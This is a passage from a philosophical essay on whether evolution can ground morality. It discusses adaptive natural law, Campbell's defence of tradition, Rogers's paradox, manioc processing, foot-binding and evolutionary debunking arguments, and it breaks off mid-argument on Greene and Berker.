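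Kitcher had made a similar suggestion in 2003. He described morality as a device for regulating conflict between sympathy and selfishness, and said that the status of moral claims depends on historical details that nobody yet knows. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, accused him of blaming science for his own ambivalence. The charge is a little unfair. The historical details could show which rules reduced conflict and how, though they could not show that reducing conflict matters most.

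### Adaptive rules as true rules

In *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law*, Faria and Campos (2021) make a bolder argument that connects moral truth directly with the success of groups. They draw on the natural law tradition, which holds that reason can discover true moral rules by studying nature.

1. Human beings can invent new rules to deal with new problems, and do not merely act on old instincts.
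2. Groups whose rules suit their circumstances tend to replace groups whose rules do not.
3. The function of moral rules is to produce cooperation that helps a group to survive and reproduce.
4. A thing is good if it performs its function.
5. So rules that help a group to survive and reproduce are objectively good, and rules that hinder it are probably false.

They support the first premise by comparing the mind with the immune system, which has some fixed defences but can also produce new antibodies and multiply the ones that work. They support the second with the example of two neighbouring African peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, who were genetically similar and lived in much the same surroundings. The Nuer's marriage customs allowed them to raise larger fighting forces, and they expanded into Dinka territory.

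Other Darwinian defenders of natural law, such as Larry Arnhart, base it on inclinations that all humans share. Faria and Campos object that evolution changes inclinations. They hold that natural law applies everywhere but requires different things in different places, much as a duty to let people travel may lead one country to drive on the left and another on the right. This is a good answer to the past-worlds premise, because if a rule is right only while it suits a group's circumstances, nobody has to follow it once those circumstances change.

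The theory also gives the elder more support than any other theory does. Faria and Campos discuss a community whose god tells it to multiply. They write that even if the god does not exist, the belief contains an "adaptive truth", and the community would do better to keep the principle than to rely on the god. They also remark that having ten children is more adaptive than having none. That is true, but the couple might have been considering three, which this comparison does not address.

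The third and fourth premises have to connect facts to values, and both are weak. Faria and Campos cite Smyth for the near-consensus that morality has an adaptive function, but Smyth's paper attacks that consensus. Performing a function also makes something good only as a thing of its kind. A thumbscrew that causes great pain is a good thumbscrew, but that does not mean anyone should use it. Similarly, a rule can be good at helping a group outgrow its neighbours without it being true that people ought to follow the rule. Otherwise, the expansion of the Nuer would be evidence that the Dinka had held false beliefs about marriage.

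Faria and Campos accept a more disturbing consequence. They argue that if favouring one's own group is adaptive, and a group that treats all groups equally will lose to groups that do not, then universal egalitarianism "cannot be true", because moral facts depend on what is adaptive. The evidence that selection between cultural groups has worked this way is mixed. But suppose the condition holds, and a people who believe in treating everyone equally refuse to attack their neighbours, who then wipe them out. According to the theory, the victims' defeat helps to show that they were mistaken in believing that their neighbours had no more right to live than they did.

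Many people will object that genocide and rape are wrong even where they are adaptive. One possible reply is that a true moral rule must be adaptive but that not every adaptive rule is true. Faria and Campos reject this reply because they think morality has no other ultimate function. They argue instead that genocide and rape are rarely adaptive in the long run.

They say that a rapist cheats on his group's rules about sex and children, and that a group with many rapists would compete badly with others. They add that rape leads to conception in only about 2% of cases. Conquerors who commit mass rape might produce a new and hostile population, or dilute the customs that had made them strong, so they would do better to raise their own birth rate. Genocide may destroy groups whose cooperation could have benefited the killers. They admit that conduct we now find unacceptable may be adaptive in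 some circumstances, but say that anyone who claims this must show that no alternative would have served the group's fitness better.

Some of this may be right as biology, but as an account of what is wrong with rape, it ignores the harm to the woman. The conquerors' only reason to spare her is that her children might make trouble for them, so if they could prevent the trouble, the theory would provide no reason to spare her. The two-group example of altruism makes the problem worse, because altruism spread faster when the more altruistic group killed off the other one.

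The theory also has a strange implication for the official. Faria and Campos think that a tribe whose members cooperate only within their families will lose to a more united one, but that strong family loyalty is an advantage when competition between tribes is weak. Whether the official should give his nephew the job would then depend partly on how dangerous the neighbouring towns are, while most applicants would think it depended on whether the nephew was the best engineer.

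Another question, a historical one, is whether the processes that shaped moral beliefs were sensitive to moral truth. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, describes how they could have been. He builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's view that coalitions of the majority in early human bands deliberately imposed rules on everyone. People who broke the rules suffered for it, so over many generations selection favoured those with a conscience. Unlike natural selection, this process was guided by the aims of the people who made the rules. If they had discovered moral truths by reasoning and enforced them, human beings might have evolved feelings that match those truths.

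Cofnas thinks this probably did not happen. The anthropological evidence suggests that early rule-makers wanted to protect their own independence and advance their common interests. These motives can explain the rules they made, and adding moral truths would not improve the explanation. He concludes that we have no need to believe in such truths. His account of the rule-makers matters here even without that conclusion, which belongs to a wider debate about whether evolution undermines moral belief. People trying to stop a bully from taking their meat may arrive at a fair rule, but its spread shows only that it suited those with the power to enforce it.

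Faria and Campos could reply that Cofnas is looking for the wrong kind of truth. On their view, moral facts are facts about what helps a group survive and reproduce, so early people who learned what worked also learned what was right. But then history cannot independently support the theory, because it can show only that groups tracked what was adaptive. The claim that they were also tracking what is right depends entirely on the premises about function.

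Cofnas also holds that the recent spread of liberal values is not evidence for or against their truth, though some philosophers take it as evidence that they are true. He attributes the spread to self-interest, the suppression of violence in richer societies, and conditions that make it easier to feel empathy. If he is right, a decline in liberal values would not be evidence against them.

Faria and Campos are more cautious about practice. They doubt anyone can work out exactly which rules would make a group adaptive, and they follow Aristotle in respecting conventions that have lasted. Someone could take that advice without believing adaptive rules are true, provided that a custom's survival is some evidence that it does good.

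## When inherited practices count as evidence

The village elder could tell the young couple only that a custom this old has probably served people well, and that they would be wise to follow it if they want what most people want. This is advice, and the couple can ask how good it is. It avoids normative sociologism because the elder no longer claims that a custom is right because it has lasted.

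### Campbell's respect for tradition

The elder would then be offering what Campbell called mediational ethics, which is advice about how to reach goals people have already chosen. Campbell thought biology and history might help predict which goals people would choose, but he admitted that the science meant to supply the advice barely existed.

Campbell turned to tradition partly because, as he pointed out in his presidential address, psychologists could not run experiments to settle how people should bring up children or how much guilt is good for them. He also suspected his colleagues of bias, because a discipline that rewards surprising ideas may attract people who are too eager to challenge received opinion. He compared customs to genes. Mutation supplies the raw material of evolution, but geneticists oppose anything that raises the mutation rate, because more than 99% of mutations are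 harmful or make no difference.

Campbell's "grudging, skeptical respect" for tradition does not require taking every commandment literally. He imagined a scale from 0 for total selfishness to 100 for total altruism, on which the best point for a complex society might be 60. If inherited tendencies pull people towards 30 and preachers urge them towards 100, they may end up at about 50. The preachers' exaggeration brings people closer to 60, but anyone who reached 100 would have gone too far. These invented numbers show how a tradition can benefit people without being right about what they should do.

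Campbell's respect did not extend to the elder's custom either. He listed taboos against birth control, along with military nationalism and the conquest of the environment, among the social adaptations that had become outmoded and threatened disaster.

### The replies in *Zygon*

The journal *Zygon* reprinted the address in September 1976 with replies, some of them friendly. Charlesworth (1976), in *Expanding Conceptual Horizons*, agreed that psychologists should take more notice of the "epistemic (if not moral) value" of tradition, a phrase that distinguishes what a tradition can teach people from whether they have to obey it. Gruner (1976), in *Social Evolution, Science, and Ethics*, advised critics of traditional morals to be somewhat diffident until scientists knew more.

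Uliassi (1976), in *Behavioral Theory, Functional Ideology, and Moral Tradition*, objected that a tradition called functional may not be functional for everyone. A caste system may keep a society stable while it harms the people at the bottom, and whoever set up the rules decided in advance who would do well under them. Uliassi thought this problem remained even if people in the lowest caste accepted their position because they expected a reward in the afterlife.

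Munroe and Munroe (1976), in *Altruistic Ethics*, accepted that the ancient civilisations all preached altruism, but thought that people in complex societies behave less altruistically than people in simpler ones. The preaching may keep their greater selfishness in check and replace the gossip and scolding that work in a village where everyone knows everyone. It also helps the rich to keep their property. Munroe and Munroe added that any "functional truth" in these codes must have been short-lived, because every society that had them has changed greatly. This argument is weak, since a society can change for reasons unrelated to its moral code, and rules against theft have outlasted many of the societies that taught them.

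The anthropologist F. T. Cloak raised the most searching doubts in *The Evolutionary Success of Altruism and Urban Social Order* (1976). Customs can pass from one person to another within hours, so a custom can spread even if it harms the people who follow it and everyone around them. Cloak called such customs parasites and gave smoking, heroin and believing advertisements as examples. He also argued that many customs are useful only because earlier customs created a need for them. Most people in a city would soon die without farming, transport and sanitation, but so many people live there only because earlier forms of these customs made it possible. Anyone who praises these customs for adapting people to their surroundings should therefore ask how much of those surroundings the customs produced.

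Cloak concluded that people cannot judge such customs one at a time. He held that all the customs that sustain a social order are good if the order is acceptable and bad if it is not. That is too sweeping, because a police state's sewers would still be worth keeping after people overthrew it. Cloak judged a society by how well it provides the satisfactions of Paleolithic hunters and gatherers, such as dancing, telling stories and sharing what they had, and he assumed that their life had been idyllic. This again makes a product of evolution the standard, and he did not explain why a pleasure acquired later, such as reading, should count for less.

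### What makes survival evidence

A custom's survival is evidence that it helps people only if helpful customs tend to last longer than others. Suppose half of a society's customs help its members and half do not. If 80% of the helpful customs last a century and only 40% of the others do, two-thirds of the survivors will be helpful. But if people copy their elders so faithfully that 80% of each kind last, half of the survivors will be helpful, the same share as at the start, so a custom's survival is not evidence that it helps people.

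Harpine (1993), in *The Appeal to Tradition*, complained that Campbell gave no criteria for deciding which traditions are out of date, and suggested some. A tradition deserves most trust if conditions have long been stable, people have had the chance to try many alternatives, and the tradition affects what people do, so that mistakes have consequences. Campbell's conditions for social evolution, such as steady selection among many small groups, suggest similar criteria. A critic deserves more of a hearing when proposing something that nobody has tried, or that the culture has suppressed without trying.

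Harpine's examples include customs that look foolish but are not. In the mountains of Peru, people eat clay with certain potatoes, and the clay absorbs the potatoes' poisons. In parts of the Mediterranean, people eat large quantities of fava beans even though everyone knows the beans make some of them seriously ill. Researchers found that the beans also increase resistance to malaria. If a government got rid of the mosquitoes, the beans would lose that benefit but would still make people ill.

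Something similar happened to the funeral feasts of the Betsileo in Madagascar. For many poor families, the feasts were once the only chance to eat meat, and in some regions a committee made sure that nobody contributed more than they could afford. Then the government began to tax the feasts in some places, and some rich families stopped contributing to their own. Poor families could fall hopelessly into debt. The Betsileo said they held the feasts because it was the custom, an explanation that would have been true both before and after the tax.

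The elder's custom does badly on Harpine's criteria because conditions in the village have changed and because few earlier generations had a reliable way to try having small families.

### Copying when conditions change

Even people who always copy successful elders can fall behind, because the elders may have been copying too. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, studied this with a mathematical model of an imaginary species that he called the snerdwump. In a simplified version, some individuals work out for themselves which behaviour suits present conditions. The right behaviour is worth b and finding it costs c, so they end up with b − c. The others, a share p of the population, copy a random member of the previous generation for free. Conditions change with probability u in each generation, and once they have changed, the old behaviour is worth nothing. (In Rogers's full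 version, outdated behaviour is as likely to help as to harm, which averages out to the same.)

Let q be the chance that a copier's behaviour is still up to date.

1. With probability 1 − p, the person whom the copier imitates worked out the behaviour first-hand, so it was up to date at that time.
2. With probability p, that person was also a copier, whose behaviour was up to date with probability q.
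3. Conditions have stayed the same since then with probability 1 − u.
4. So q = (1 − u)(1 − p + pq), which gives q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p).

Copiers gain bq on average. They do well when they are rare, because nearly everyone they imitate has checked the facts. As copying spreads, fewer people check and q falls. Copying stops spreading when copiers and learners do equally well, which happens when q = 1 − c/b.

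If b = 1 and c = 0.4, copying settles at these levels.

| Chance of change per generation (u) | Share who copy (p) | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 or more | 0% | 0.6 |

The more often conditions change, the fewer people copy. When u is 0.1, the first copier in a population of learners gets 0.9, but once the share of copiers has settled, copiers and learners both get 0.6 (last column), the same as if nobody had ever copied. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox. In the top row, a third of the population follows an outdated practice.

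A practice that nearly everyone has copied can still fit present conditions well if those conditions seldom change. Rogers calculated that for 90% of the population to be copiers, with a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and the environment, the environment would have to change on average only once every 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years.

The result depends on the snerdwumps copying unintelligently. They don't prefer to copy successful individuals, they never improve what they copy, and they can't decide when to copy and when to find out for themselves. Rogers listed these omissions himself and thought that some of them might explain why human culture seems useful. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that adding different ages to the model does not change the result, and cites a more general finding that culture raises average success only if it makes individual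 learning easier or more accurate.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a strategy that works, in which critical learners copy first and work things out for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose everyone in the top row of the table does this and can tell immediately and without effort whether a behaviour works. Copying then succeeds 90% of the time. The remaining 10% find something better themselves, which lowers their success by 0.4, so average success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. People also improve on what they copy, until they can do things that nobody could have worked out in a lifetime. Rats pick up food preferences from one another, but as Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out, any rat could have learned those preferences alone.

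Critical learning is close to the attitude that Campbell recommended to psychologists. But it requires people to notice when a custom is failing, and it's easier to apply to food than to morals. Rogers assumed that the value of a behaviour does not depend on how many others adopt it. He warned that his model was therefore probably a poor guide to social behaviour, whose value usually does depend on how many others adopt it.

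### Bitter manioc

Some customs protect people from dangers that they would not notice until it was too late. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is bitter manioc, a root crop that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the roots would be much quicker, and would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide could still cause goitre or nerve damage in people who ate the roots for years.

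A critical learner might therefore do worse here than someone who copies everything. She skips the two-day wait, her family stays well, and she concludes that her grandmother waited for no reason. If anyone falls ill years later, she will have little reason to connect the illness with skipping the wait.

Two main kinds of evidence support Henrich's account. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide in manioc at different stages of Tukanoan processing and found that the full procedure removes nearly all of it. Henrich also compares the Amazon with Africa. Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian techniques, and cyanide poisoning from manioc is still a health problem in parts of the continent.

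Many African communities have their own effective methods of processing manioc, such as soaking the roots for several days, which complicates the comparison with Africa. Outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis of the legs linked to manioc, have often followed drought, war or shortcuts in processing. In one region of Zaire, researchers traced the disease to shorter soaking by families who had begun to sell more of their manioc. This supports Henrich's point that people may not see the danger in leaving out a step.

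Researchers also disagree about how much the people who developed such techniques understood. The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in 2020 that theories of cumulative culture pay too little attention to people's ability to reason about how techniques work. The Tukanoans have some understanding of the roots they handle, since they know that some varieties of manioc are poisonous and others are safe. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich stress the gradual accumulation of locally useful techniques, but nobody recorded how manioc processing developed. It may have taken centuries of lucky accidents, a few careful observers, or both.

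Whichever it was, a visitor to a Tukanoan village who does not know the chemistry has good reason to copy every step. The custom deals with a constant danger, and the people who follow it all want it to work because they would be poisoned if it failed. A chemist who can measure the cyanide might find a shorter method that is just as safe.

### Foot-binding

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years. A mother usually began when the girl was a small child, bending the toes under the sole and wrapping the foot tightly to keep it from growing. This was extremely painful, left many women barely able to walk, and could cause fatal infections. By the nineteenth century the custom was nearly universal in many districts, so anyone who judged customs by their age and popularity would have approved of it.

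In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained footbinding's survival as a trap that no family could escape on its own. If families with sons insist on brides with bound feet, a family that spares its daughter may leave her unable to marry. Suppose parents value a good marriage for their daughter at 10 and count her suffering as a loss of 4. As long as everyone else binds, a family gets 6 by binding and 0 by refusing. If no family bound its daughters' feet, every family would get 10. Parents who love their daughters and hate the custom will therefore continue to practice it.

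Foot-binding fits Cloak's complaint about customs that adapt people to conditions the customs created. Bound feet helped a girl to marry only because other families bound their daughters' feet too. Rogers's assumption that a behaviour's value is independent of its popularity therefore fails in this case.

Mackie's main evidence is how footbinding ended. An emperor's ban in the seventeenth century had failed because it did not change what families expected of a bride. Around 1900, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Members' children could marry one another, so parents who joined were no longer hurting their daughters' chances of marriage. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899, and by 1919 there were no new cases. A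 custom that people valued for its own sake, or that met some deep need, would probably not have collapsed within a generation.

Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offered a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women in rural China. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting at work such as spinning and weaving, which earned money for the household, and that the custom declined when factory-made cloth destroyed that trade. If they are right, foot-binding was useful after all, and pledges did less to end it than Mackie thought.

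But foot-binding helped the household while harming the girl, and Uliassi's question of whom a custom serves matters on either account. People who might have changed the manioc custom risked poisoning themselves if they made a mistake, whereas a six-year-old girl had no say in whether her mother bound her feet. So the survival of foot-binding shows at most that it suited the adults who decided, given what other adults were doing.

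### A test for overriding evolution

Doctors face a similar question about bodies. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg discuss drugs and other treatments meant to improve healthy people. They first ask why, if a change would be such an improvement, human beings haven't already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer.

- **Changed trade-offs.** The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. When food was scarce, a brain that used more might have cost more than it was worth, but most people can now easily afford the extra calories.
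- **Different values.** Selection favours whatever spreads genes, and people want other things too. Contraception lowers fitness, but it has made many people's lives better.
- **Limits on what evolution could build.** Selection works through small steps and cannot reach a better design if the steps on the way are harmful. The appendix may be an example, if a slightly smaller one would be more likely to become inflamed.

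If none of these answers is available, Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, because the existing trait may have a benefit that nobody has spotted.

The answers closely match the case against normative biologism. The point about changed trade-offs is the past-worlds premise applied to a particular trait. The is-ought gap matters in practice because fitness differs from what people value, so a trait can be perfectly adapted and still be worth changing.

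Campbell's limit on altruism belongs partly under values and partly under limits. A gene that makes people sacrifice themselves for strangers will usually die out even if everyone would be happier in a population that had it, so its absence isn't evidence that such a population would be worse off. Such a population may also be unattainable, because the first altruists would leave fewer children than their neighbours. Foot-binding was a similar trap, except that families could escape it by agreeing to stop.

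The test is useful only if people have to support their answers, since anyone can make up a story about how conditions have changed. Townspeople who want an official to stop favouring his nephew can point to a specific change, which is that he now works for strangers. They can also point to a difference in values, since they care more about clean water than about his genes. Someone who wanted to weaken parents' attachment to their babies would find the test much harder to pass, because nearly everyone wants babies to be well cared for, and loving parents usually care for them best.

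Like mediational ethics, the test takes people's goals for granted. Bostrom and Sandberg also designed it for organisms, which have been under strong selection for a very long time. Anyone applying it to a custom would first have to show that selection has been effective enough to make the opening question a serious one. Hayek wanted critics of established rules to carry the burden of proof, but that burden should be lighter for a rule that spread by conformity than for one that outcompeted many alternatives.

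### Whether human nature limits morality

Some conservatives appeal to evolution to show what is possible rather than what is good.

1. Selection gave human beings strong loyalty to their own group and little concern for outsiders.
2. Upbringing and institutions cannot do much to change this.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what human beings cannot do.
4. So nobody has a duty to show much concern for outsiders.

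The third premise of this argument connects the facts to duties, so the argument does not try to cross the is-ought gap. It also doesn't require anyone to think group loyalty is good. Gruner had suggested something similar in general terms when he wrote that the facts of nature probably set limits to the "permissible content of ethics".

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call arguments of this kind "evoconservative" and replied to them in a 2015 paper and at greater length in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They begin by arguing that much of what these arguments rule out has already happened. Over the last three centuries, large numbers of people have come to believe that foreigners, slaves and members of other races have the same basic rights as they do, and that the suffering of animals matters too. Campaigners gave up time, money and sometimes safety for beings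 who could neither repay nor threaten them. Kin selection, reciprocity and competition between groups do not explain this well. Buchanan and Powell attribute it to people's ability to reason about their moral rules and change them.

They also dispute the idea that hostility to outsiders is fixed. In early human environments, strangers could bring disease, take scarce food or attack, but they could also be good partners for trade and marriage. Selection would then have favoured people who became hostile when they saw signs of danger and friendlier when they didn't. If so, better public health, more wealth and reliable courts can widen people's concern to include outsiders without any change in their genes.

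Cloak had criticised conservatives in a similar way. He thought they attributed the surroundings to which customs must adapt to God or human nature, even though earlier customs had created much of those surroundings and people could create different ones.

Buchanan and Powell's historical argument refutes the claim that human beings cannot care about outsiders, because some people have done so. It doesn't show how far such concern can go. Their explanation of when people become more inclusive is harder to test, and the history doesn't always neatly fit it. For example, the British Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, during a long war with France. Buchanan and Powell could answer that danger usually makes people less inclusive, but not always, and that Britain was still richer and more secure than most countries.

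If Buchanan and Powell are right, moral progress is also fragile, as they accept. An epidemic, a famine or a politician who persuades people that outsiders are dangerous could bring the old hostility back. A conservative could then drop the claim about impossibility and advise reformers to protect the conditions in which people are generous, and to avoid designing institutions that work only if everyone is generous. Reformers could take that advice without giving up any of their aims.

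Some aims may still be too demanding for people. Campbell suggested that researchers study the moral teachings of new kinds of community, including the Israeli kibbutzim. In many of these collective settlements, children slept in communal houses instead of with their parents, partly because the founders wanted to reduce the family's influence. More and more parents wanted their children at home at night, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had abandoned the practice. A biologist who knew how strongly selection favours attachment between parents and children could have predicted trouble. But the kibbutzim were also changing economically and in other ways by then, and several generations had already grown up in the communal houses.

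## The objection that the critics' own values evolved

The founders of the kibbutzim valued equality, and the parents wanted their children at home at night. The love of equality may have an evolutionary history, as the parents' attachment to their children does, even though it seems like a value people chose. If Christopher Boehm is right that early human bands punished bullies, selection may have favoured people who resented bullies.

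Other values critics of normative biologism have relied on may also have evolved, such as Thomas Henry Huxley's preference for the philanthropist over the thief. Campbell invited this objection by hoping that evolutionary theory would predict which ultimate goals people choose. If it can, selection presumably helped to produce his own goal, the continuance of human life under humane conditions.

The objection runs as follows.

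1. Critics reject evolution as a moral standard because of values such as fairness and concern for strangers.
2. Biological and social evolution produced those values.
3. If evolution's products have moral authority, evolution is a standard after all.
4. If they have none, the critics' values have none either.
5. So rejecting evolution as a standard either fails or leaves no standard at all.

Critics can accept some evolved values and reject others. They deny that a value's evolutionary origin gives it authority, but some evolved values may have authority for other reasons. Suppose a boy is taught long division at school and is also taught there that everyone in the next valley is a thief. He can stop believing things just because he learned them at school and still use long division.

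Part of the case is also independent of the critics' values. Whatever their views on fairness, anyone can see that white hares do badly when the snow melts early, and that a conclusion about duty does not follow from a premise about hares.

This answers the objection as it stands. A stronger version is that the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs removes whatever support they seemed to have.

### Morality as a useful illusion

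Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kahane (2011) sets out its general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. Applied to a moral belief, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. Evolution explains why people hold the belief.
2. Evolution does not track moral truth, so it could have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So people are not justified in holding the belief.

Pellegrino (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, illustrates the idea with a man called Jones, who believes that it rained in France today because a hypnotist who knew nothing about the weather made him believe it. It did rain in France, so Jones is right. But once he learns about the hypnotist, he should stop relying on the belief until he has checked a forecast or asked someone in France, though he should not conclude that it didn't rain.

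Edward O. Wilson and Michael Ruse drew a stronger conclusion about morality. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), they argued that people inherit biases in how their minds develop, which make some choices come more easily than others. Their clearest evidence concerned colour. The Dani of New Guinea had very few colour words, so researchers taught one group of volunteers new words centred on blue, green, yellow and red, and another group words for shades in between. The first group learned about twice as fast.

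Ruse and Wilson's main moral example was incest between brothers and sisters. Children who grow up together before the age of about six seldom find each other attractive as adults, even if they are unrelated and their families want them to marry. Ruse and Wilson thought that selection had produced this aversion because inbred children are more often ill, and that incest taboos grew out of it. Their account of this taboo is plausible, but they admitted that it covers only a small part of morality. Their suggestion that ideas of fairness have a similar source was more speculative.

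Ruse and Wilson believed that selection also gave people the impression that morality is objective. Someone who thinks that helping a neighbour is a duty will do it more reliably than someone who works out the advantages each time, and over many generations this reliability is an advantage. Ruse and Wilson concluded that the impression is an illusion. They argued that an objective morality would be redundant, since people would think about right and wrong as they do even without one. They also imagined intelligent aliens who had evolved to regard cannibalism and killing one's parents as highly moral.

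Neither argument shows that there are no moral truths. Jones would have believed it was raining in France even if it had been dry, but his belief could still have been true. The aliens show that evolution can produce conflicting moral codes, but one of those codes might still be correct. Ruse and Wilson themselves remarked that if there were objective moral principles, perhaps cannibalism would be obligatory. That is a reason to doubt that people know what the principles are, but not a reason to doubt that they exist.

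The illusion thesis is almost the opposite of normative biologism. A normative biologist says the official's preference for his nephew is right because selection produced it. According to Ruse and Wilson, selection explains why the official feels a duty to his nephew and why the other applicants feel cheated, but neither feeling corresponds to an objective moral fact. The thesis also leaves Wilson's earlier proposal that the survival of the human gene pool is a fundamental value without any objective basis.

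They were not consistent about this. They wrote that explaining altruistic feelings "does not lead automatically" to recommending them, but they also rejected an absolute distinction between "is" and "ought" and hoped that biology would make moral agreements sounder. If "sounder" means that people will find the agreements easier to keep, this is what Campbell called mediational ethics. If it means morally better, they need a standard that their theory does not supply.

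Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, shows that the evolutionary function of a moral rule can leave open which division of benefits is fair. He argues that moral rules and feelings evolved to help people cooperate when each could gain in the short run by cheating. Suppose that two people get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they cheat each other. Both have reason to keep cooperating if they will meet again. If the second person instead gets 15 from mutual cooperation and 10 from mutual cheating, both still gain by cooperating. A moral rule could therefore serve its evolutionary function while dividing the benefits equally or very unequally.

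### From illusion to lack of justification

The philosopher Richard Joyce reached a more careful conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). As Kahane explains, Joyce pointed out that scientists can describe how the human moral sense evolved without assuming that anything was really right or wrong in the ancestral environment. He inferred that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs "one way or the other". Like Jones, they might be right, but they are not justified in being confident.

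Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people had evolved under the conditions of hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Joyce argues that these people would feel as certain as anyone does now.

Joyce thought that people could keep using moral language as a useful fiction without believing it. They would need practical reasons to do so, such as an interest in getting on with others, that the debunking argument does not undermine. But selection has shaped concern for one's own welfare at least as plainly as it has shaped morality. If the argument undermines that concern too, nobody has a reason to maintain the fiction.

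His conclusion would not help a normative biologist even if it were correct. "People ought to do what selection favours" is itself a moral belief, so if no moral belief has support, neither does this one. Under such a theory, the official might not be to blame for favouring his nephew, but the people who dismissed him for it would not be to blame either.

Sharon Street makes a similar argument against realists about value in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Realists, in her sense, hold that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. She starts from the claim that selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures who saw danger to themselves as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.

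Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these influenced the judgments people later put into words. She does not claim that anyone inherits a belief such as "I ought to help those who help me". If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males might often feel that killing another male's young was called for, and the considered moral views of both sexes would probably be different.

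Realists then have to say how this influence is related to the truth about value. Street argues that if there is no relation, relying on selection to guide our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine our course. We would reach the truth only by luck. If selection had given us answers no more reliable than coin tosses to ten independent yes-or-no questions about value, the chance of getting at least eight right would be about 5%.

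If realists say instead that selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. Parents who felt that they had to feed their children kept more of them alive. This explains the feeling without assuming that the parents had noticed a moral truth, just as a reflex explains why people pull their hands away from a hot stove. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the hypothesis that Street rejects. Faria and Campos avoid the problem by defining moral truth in terms of what helps a group survive, but few people would accept that definition.

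Street concludes that realism is false, but not that nothing matters. She holds that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. On one version of this view, a judgment about what someone has reason to do is true if it would survive scrutiny in light of that person's other values. The official can therefore be wrong in thinking he should favor his nephew if that preference conflicts with things he cares about more. His attitudes set the standard whatever their origin, so natural selection has no special authority.

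This view has an unwelcome consequence in the case of Street's lion-like people. If their values were fully coherent and supported killing another male's young, they would be making no mistake by the only standard that applies to them. Someone who thinks they would still be wrong, because of what happens to the young, is still a realist and has to answer Street's dilemma.

### Intuitions about unfamiliar problems

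Other philosophers have used evolution to discredit only some moral judgments. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, thinks people should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) rejects evolution as a moral standard but thinks an evolutionary explanation can weaken confidence in moral intuitions, the judgments people make without reasoning.

His main example is a pair of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In the first case, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing the stranger, although each choice sacrifices one person to save five.

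The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. They proposed that the thought of harming someone at close quarters sets off an emotional response, while people who approve of sacrificing one to save five rely more on deliberate reasoning. Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only by hitting, pushing, strangling or using simple weapons, so they evolved a strong reaction to violence of that kind but not to newer ways of causing harm, such as pulling a railway switch.

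The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2009 Greene and colleagues found that 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. This suggests that using one's own muscles makes a large difference. But in an earlier experiment, a distracting mental task slowed down people who chose to sacrifice one person and did not make that choice less common. The theory would have predicted that fewer people would choose it.

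In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient. He thinks quick moral reactions can work well only if genes, culture or personal experience have had a chance to adjust them to the kind of problem involved. He says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they worked well on problems that are new in all three respects, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning there. In an article with the same title, Greene (2014) argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

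Greene's argument applies the past-worlds premise to moral judgment, but imperfectly. A taste for sugar once helped people get enough calories, and it now does that job badly. Greene needs to say what moral intuitions used to do well. If his answer is that they spread genes, they were never a guide to right and wrong, even for familiar problems. The argument works better if his answer is that they prevented serious harm. People who recoil from a punch but feel little about dropping a bomb from a great height are badly equipped to prevent harm in a world with bombers. That criticism relies on the goal of preventing harm, which Greene and his readers already share.

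Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, makes a related objection. He first rejects the argument that people should distrust intuitions against pushing the stranger because those intuitions evolved for other conditions. He replies that the opposing intuitions presumably have an evolutionary history too, as does the ability to do mathematics and science. He then considers what he regards as Singer and Greene's better argument.

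1. Intuitions against pushing the stranger respond to how close and personal the harm is.
2. How close and personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
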